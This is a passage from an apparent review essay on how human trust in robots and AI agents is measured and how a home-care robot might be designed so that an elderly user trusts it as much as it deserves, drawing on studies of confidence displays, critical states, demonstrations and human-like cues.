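Korpan proposes that the people who will live or work with a robot help write the questions. They would first say what affects their trust. After using the robot, they would answer a draft questionnaire, mark each question as essential, useful or unnecessary, and explain in interviews whether it let them express what they felt. The researchers would revise the questions and repeat the process until the questions stopped changing.

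One earlier project took something like the first step by using a card game to interview older adults about robot assistants. The topics that mattered to them included privacy, control, companionship and scepticism. None of the 16 words in the first version of the MDMT is about privacy or control. A care home that relied on this questionnaire could conclude that residents trusted a robot without learning that they turned the robot to face the wall when they undressed.

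If every community writes its own questionnaire, as Korpan proposes, researchers can't tell whether one group trusts a robot more than another. They could reduce the problem by using a common set of questions everywhere and adding local ones. Korpan has not yet built the proposed measure, so it is also unknown whether a group's questions would stabilise, as the process requires. But the criticism of existing scales doesn't depend on that, because good statistics can't make up for a topic the scale leaves out.

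### What behaviour adds and what it misses

Measuring behaviour has several advantages over using questionnaires. Participants don't have to decide what "sincere" means for a machine or predict what they would do in a situation they have never faced. A choice that requires them to give something up is also harder to make just to please the experimenter. And a computer can record every decision without interrupting the task, while repeated questionnaires might make people think about trust.

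The main disadvantage of measuring trust through behaviour is that people also comply for reasons other than trust, such as seeing no other exit in the evacuation experiments, or expecting the drone in Xie and colleagues' game to make the choice they wanted. Researchers can narrow down the reasons by asking participants afterwards whether they noticed an alternative and what they expected to happen.

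A single yes-or-no choice is also a crude measure. When everyone followed Robinette's robot, their behaviour could not show whether some trusted it more than others. Raising the stakes step by step gives a finer measure. If a failure would harm a person *L* times as much as a success would benefit her, using the robot is worthwhile when its chance of success is above *L* / (*L* + 1). Suppose she lets it carry objects for which *L* is 4 and 9, but refuses when *L* is 19. If she goes by expected value, she is acting as though its chance of success were between 90 and 95 per cent. If she says she thinks it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the gap suggests that she refused out of caution rather than doubt about its skill.

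Counting how often someone agrees with an agent's advice can exaggerate its influence. Suppose a radiologist and an AI model look at 100 scans and independently agree on 70. After seeing the model's answers, she switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. She now agrees with it on 82 per cent of the scans, but she switched in only 40 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed. To measure this, a researcher has to record the radiologist's answers before showing her the model's.

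Two behaviours that both seem to show trust can also change independently. Chancey and colleagues distinguished complying with an alarm, which means responding when it sounds, from relying on it, which means not checking while it is silent. An operator who has heard many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm without checking any more often when it is quiet. Yamani and colleagues report that trust ratings helped to explain how false alarms affected compliance, but not how they affected reliance. Recording only one of these behaviours would have given a misleading picture of how trust affects the use of alarms.

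Law and Scheutz found that behavioural tests have rarely measured beliefs about intentions. To measure them, a researcher needs to give participants a choice in which the agent's motives matter but its skill hardly does. For example, a woman who asks an AI agent to buy her a used car could decide whether to tell it the most she would pay. If she thinks it may be working for the seller, she will keep the figure to herself, however good she thinks it is at finding cars. If she withholds the figure but lets it check the car's service history, she probably doubts its loyalty and not its competence.

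Sometimes a change in ratings has no visible effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues' participants reported lower human-like trust in a supposedly Chinese chatbot, but after three rounds of debate it had changed their opinions about as much as a supposedly American one had. The ratings can still be meaningful, because changing one's mind about social media or government surveillance in a survey exposes a person to little harm. The experiment shows that people can be persuaded by an agent's arguments without having much confidence in its motives, but they might still refuse to tell it anything private.

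The following table matches each conception to a suitable measure and lists what else could affect the result.

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable measure | What else can affect the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the person think the machine is competent? | MDMT performance items, or estimates of its success rate at a named task | A good or bad general impression |
| Does she think it has good intentions? | MDMT moral items with "Does Not Fit", or a choice in which motive matters more than skill | Different readings of moral words; the feeling that she has to answer |
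| What is her overall attitude to it? | Jian and colleagues' trust and distrust items, scored separately | Negative wording; a mixture of competence and intentions |
| Is she willing to be vulnerable to it? | Items adapted from Mayer and Davis, with a definite task and a definite loss | The stakes she imagines; her alternatives |
| Does she rely on it? | Delegation, compliance when they disagree, or how seldom she checks | Workload, self-confidence, obedience, orders, having no other choice |
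| Does her trust match its competence? | Her estimated success rate for each task, compared with the real one | Too few trials to establish the real rate |

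## What each conception asks of a designer

Suppose a company is designing a home-care robot for an elderly woman who lives alone. The robot will fetch her medicine and talk with her during the day. The company wants her to trust the robot as much as it deserves, but how its engineers should design it depends on their conception of trust.

| If trust is | The brief for the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Willingness to be vulnerable | Limit what a mistake can cost her. Let her undo things, ask before doing anything new, and give her someone to ring who can put a mistake right. |
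| Belief in competence | Show her how well it does each task, when it is unsure, and how it handles difficult moments. |
| Belief in good intentions | Show her how it weighs her wishes against other aims, who pays for it, and who receives what it hears. |

A robot could meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, it might never make a mistake with someone's tablets but still sell what it hears to an insurer.

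### Changing what she can lose

Under the first brief, a designer can reduce the possible loss without improving the robot's skill. For example, a cabinet that releases one dose at a time prevents the robot from bringing the woman a week's supply. If that cuts the possible loss from 99 times her gain from a success to 19 times, the minimum success rate at which the robot is worth using falls from 99 to 95 per cent.

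Mayer and colleagues would say that she may now hand over the task without trusting the robot any more than before, while Wisniewski and colleagues would say that her trust has increased. The company would notice the difference if she moved to a house without the cabinet and refused to let the robot handle her tablets.

The designer can also make mistakes easier to undo. The user can send back the wrong box of medicine before she swallows any, and if the robot keeps its recordings in the house until the next morning, she can erase them before anyone else hears them.

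Consent has to cover more than the purchase, because people care how far an agent goes on its own. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a study of AI agents that offer help without waiting for a request. In 88.3 per cent of comparisons between agents whose work was equally good, participants preferred the one that respected their wishes about how far to intervene. Trust fell when an agent repeatedly ignored those wishes, and did not always recover when the agent began to respect them. The designer could therefore let the woman choose, for each task, whether the robot makes a suggestion, asks before acting or acts without asking.

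Recourse has to come from the company, since the robot itself cannot compensate her.

### How sure is the robot?

The second brief requires a separate record for each task. The designer could also have the robot say how sure it is each time: "I am 90 per cent sure these are your evening tablets."

People don't agree on what a confidence percentage means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A clearer display would give the count behind the figure, such as "The robot brought the right box 90 of the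 last 100 times it reported this level of confidence."

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most also saw some indication of its confidence or its sources. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The indicators slightly changed people's opinions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, which makes sense because they no longer needed an estimate. But the woman may never learn whether the robot was right about a side effect, so a misleading indicator could influence her for much longer than it influenced the participants.

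Hedging can also make people reject good advice. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. Both findings can be true if hedging makes people accept fewer answers, right or wrong. Suppose a robot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its user accepts 90 per cent of each. If hedging lowers both rates to 70 per cent, she accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but only 56 right ones instead of 72. Hedging helps her only if the robot does it mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

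A badly calibrated confidence display can still help people who find out the results. In the *Learning to Trust* (2026) experiment, participants learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether reliability figures measured from an agent's behavior help users more than the agent's own statements of confidence.

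Reasons that a person can check may be more useful than a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied when people answering questions with an AI switched to its answer. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The robot could similarly hold the box beside the prescription so that the woman can compare the names.

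Designers can't judge a display by trust ratings alone. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, similarly report that confidence scores can help people calibrate their trust without necessarily improving the decisions they make with an AI. Their review also covers non-visual displays, such as a simulated car that released a lemon scent when it became less reliable and lavender when it became more reliable, which helped drivers adjust their trust.

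### Showing the critical moments

A success rate doesn't show where a robot fails, and watching it for an hour may show only easy cases. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people what the robot does in "critical states", the few situations in which its choice of action matters greatly.

Their method uses the robot's estimates of how well each action will turn out, and treats a situation as critical if the best action scores much higher than the average of all available actions. Suppose the care robot can pass a chair on the left, pass it on the right or wait, and estimates scores of 10, 9 and 8. The best is only 1 point above the average. In front of two similar boxes, it estimates 10 for asking the woman which is hers and −20 for taking either box without asking. The average is −10, so the best action is 20 points above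 it. With a threshold of 5, the robot would show her the situation with the boxes but not the one with the chair.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea with 60 people and two simulated self-driving cars. The cars crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations the first could handle. For each car, participants saw ten critical moments, ten random moments, or a minute of ordinary driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical moments were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse car. Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better car, but not significantly.

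They were also less inclined than the other participants to take control from either car. Seeing critical moments therefore helped people compare the cars, but it may also have given them too much confidence in the worse one.

A missing critical moment is harder to notice. In an earlier test with 72 people and the video game Pong, trust fell sharply when the program made a wrong move in a critical moment, but did not fall significantly when the program failed to treat an important moment as critical. The woman might see the robot choose carefully between two boxes and never notice that its list of critical moments omits her refusing a tablet. If she did notice, she would learn about the robot's priorities as well as its skill.

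### Robots that reveal their objectives

The third brief requires the robot to reveal those priorities. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car choose examples of its driving that would teach people how it weighed safety against speed. Speeding up to cut in front of another car reveals much more than changing lanes on an empty road, which a cautious car and an aggressive one would both do.

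To choose the examples, the car needs a model of how people learn from them. In the simplest model, the viewer rules out every objective for which the route she saw would not be exactly the best. A single example can then be enough, but real people cannot judge routes that precisely. In the model that worked best, the viewer rules out an objective only if its ideal route would look clearly different from the one she saw.

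People who saw examples chosen with this second model predicted the car's behaviour in new situations better than people who saw the single example chosen with the first (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than people who saw random examples (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that performance depended on whether people had seen both of the car's possible responses to a kind of situation, and hardly at all on the number of examples. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it always merged in front, and did worse than people who had seen neither. When the car also showed examples of each response, people predicted its behaviour better than those who saw random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). A care robot that demonstrates waking its user for a vital tablet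 should therefore also demonstrate letting her sleep when a tablet can wait.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests and extra lessons to teaching by demonstration. In one of their games, a delivery robot makes a two-move detour to avoid mud, so a learner can infer that the penalty for crossing mud is at least two moves. The robot then drives through mud when the detour would take four moves, so the penalty is at most four; its true value is three. If a learner predicts the robot's route wrongly, the program shows her the right one and gives her another demonstration and test.

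Among 204 people, this method reduced prediction errors by 43 per cent compared with demonstrations alone. Errors were measured by how many points the robot would lose on the routes people predicted. But both groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so a company that only asked its customers whether they understood would have missed the benefit.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested a further variation, in which some learners corrected mistaken demonstrations. The study found no significant improvement in their predictions or in how well they remembered the lesson, but it had only 39 participants. Of the 25 people who had to explain their predictions, 15 mostly reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs, which supports an assumption behind this kind of teaching.

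All this teaching assumes that people already know what the robot's goals might include. Lee and colleagues told participants which features earned or lost points, so they only had to work out how much each one counted. If the care robot's maker earns a commission on certain medicines and the woman doesn't know, demonstrations about sleep and punctuality will not reveal it. The maker could also choose demonstrations in which its interests match the woman's. Someone independent should therefore choose at least some of the demonstrations.

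A robot that can talk could explain itself, and recent work suggests what it might say. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) distinguishes an agent's current state, its reasoning and its planned actions. The robot could say that it is carrying the evening tablets, that it came early because supper is at six, and that if the woman doesn't take them, it will tell her daughter. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a robot that chooses the most informative parts of its plan to tell someone it meets in a warehouse corridor. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm says which part of its objective it is unsure about, then asks the person to demonstrate what she wants.

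People may not believe these explanations. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) found in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* that many participants questioned whether a robot was telling the truth about why it acted as it did. Users can at least watch a demonstration for themselves.

A robot that sends its recordings to an insurer fetches tablets in the same way as one that doesn't, so neither words nor demonstrations can easily show where the recordings go. The company would have to publish who pays for the robot and who receives each kind of data, let outsiders inspect the system, and fit a switch that cuts the microphone's power.

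### Misleading cues

People will also judge the robot by its face and voice. Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that this is often a mistake. A person who follows our gaze is usually attending to the same thing and understands what we are saying. A simple program can make a robot's eyes follow our gaze without any understanding. People may then trust the robot because of behavior that would be good evidence of understanding in a person.

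Malle and colleagues cite research in which people inferred from a robot's arms and fingers that it could perceive, learn and act, and from its eyelashes, skin and clothing that it had feelings and a sense of right and wrong. People can therefore misjudge a robot's competence because of its hands or its intentions because of its face.

When people see a robot show one skill, they also infer others that usually go with it in humans. Malle and colleagues imagine a robot that can tutor a child but doesn't notice when the child is choking on a toy. Another of their examples, a robot that asks "How are you?" but cannot answer the same question, is dated now that chatbots converse fluently. But this fluency makes the problem worse, since a robot that talks well about medicine may still be unable to read a smudged label.

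Telling people the truth about a robot may not be enough to change how they respond to it. In one study, people took the visual perspective of a very human-like robot even after reading that it was a wax figure. Malle and colleagues recommend "restrained design", which avoids signals that suggest more ability than the robot has, and adding new abilities in small, well-tested steps. They contrast the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whose abilities grew gradually and are easy to check, with the humanoid Pepper, which its maker advertised as having an "emotional engine". They also warn that a robot that tailors explanations to its user may seem to care about her. Methods that reveal a robot's competence could therefore create false beliefs about its intentions.

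In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an experiment on Reddit to test whether signs of capability spread to other judgements in this way. They showed 270 American users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked the facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

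People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but after correction for the number of tests, they did not rate it significantly more intelligent, able, honest or benevolent. The explanation had no reliable effect on these ratings either, and a quarter of the people who received it did not report seeing one. On this evidence, a list of features does not make people think an assistant means them well, although a study of this size could have missed small effects.

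Mao and colleagues asked people how much the assistant seemed like a person, but did not vary how human it looked. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who found it more person-like also rated it as more benevolent, but not as more honest or able. This fits the idea that human-like features make people believe in a machine's good intentions. But people might instead describe an assistant as person-like because they think it cares about them. The experiment doesn't refute Malle and colleagues, since a text panel is a much weaker social signal than a robot with eyes and hands. A better test would vary how human the same assistant's voice and name were, and measure which ratings changed.

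### Should a care robot be warm?

A robot's warm manner may do people good even if it is poor evidence of good intentions. Malle and colleagues mention robots that calm people with dementia and robots that encourage autistic children to form social bonds. They accept that deception is not always objectionable if it benefits the user and someone manages the risks carefully. On this view, a lonely woman who enjoys talking to her robot really does benefit, even if the robot has no feelings or intentions behind its warm manner.

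The opposing argument is that a robot's warmth leads people to confide in it without good reason. Malle and colleagues report that people will disclose negative information about themselves to humanoid agents, although such a robot keeps that information no more private than a phone would. They also note that people tend to apply the rules of politeness and reciprocity to machines. If a robot admits to a weakness, as some experimental robots do, its user may feel obliged to confide something in return. The people who most need comfort may also be the least able to judge what the robot does with the information they share.

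The two sides disagree less if we separate the robot's manner from what happens to the woman's words. A kind voice can comfort her even if no recording leaves the house, and then confiding in the robot does her little harm. If the robot sends notes to her nurse, it can say so before a conversation turns to her health, and she can decide whether to go on. Someone with dementia may forget the warning within minutes, so for her the company has to restrict the data itself. Warmth is much harder to defend when it serves the company, as when the robot uses a friendly chat to sell her a more expensive subscription.

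Data limits don't answer every objection. For example, someone with dementia may be calm only because she believes the robot loves her. A trust questionnaire can't settle whether that comfort justifies the false belief, because that is a moral question.

### Where the briefs conflict

The company needs a record of what the robot did so that the woman has recourse, but it should keep as little as possible of what she said to protect her confidences. It can largely do both by recording which box the robot took and when, but not her conversation. However, if she later complains that the robot gave her bad advice, there will be no recording to prove it.

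The first brief also conflicts with the second, because a person fully protected from a robot's mistakes may never learn how often it makes them. Suppose the robot reaches for the wrong box one time in ten, and the cabinet stays locked whenever it does. After 60 deliveries, the woman has seen 60 successes. In the simple Beta model, her trust is 61/62, or 0.98, although the robot is right only 90 per cent of the time. If she takes it to her sister's house, which has no such cabinet, she will trust it too much.

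The designer can solve this without removing the protection. The robot could tell her that the cabinet stopped it six times. If she counts those as failures, her trust falls to 55/62, or 0.89. She can also practise with vitamins, where a mix-up does little harm. Since trust in competence carries over mainly between similar tasks, she will learn more about how it handles medicine this way than by watching it fetch mugs.

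The woman can't learn how much vulnerability she is willing to accept by practising without risk. Mehrotra and colleagues, like Jacovi and colleagues, doubt that experiments without risk show trust at all. Of the user studies they reviewed, 78.3 per cent included some risk, but mostly to points or bonus pay, and only one used a task that was itself dangerous. The woman may be happy with the robot until the first night it chooses her tablets without a safeguard. The company could let the robot handle real doses gradually, starting with those for which a mistake would do least harm, and let her decide when to go further.
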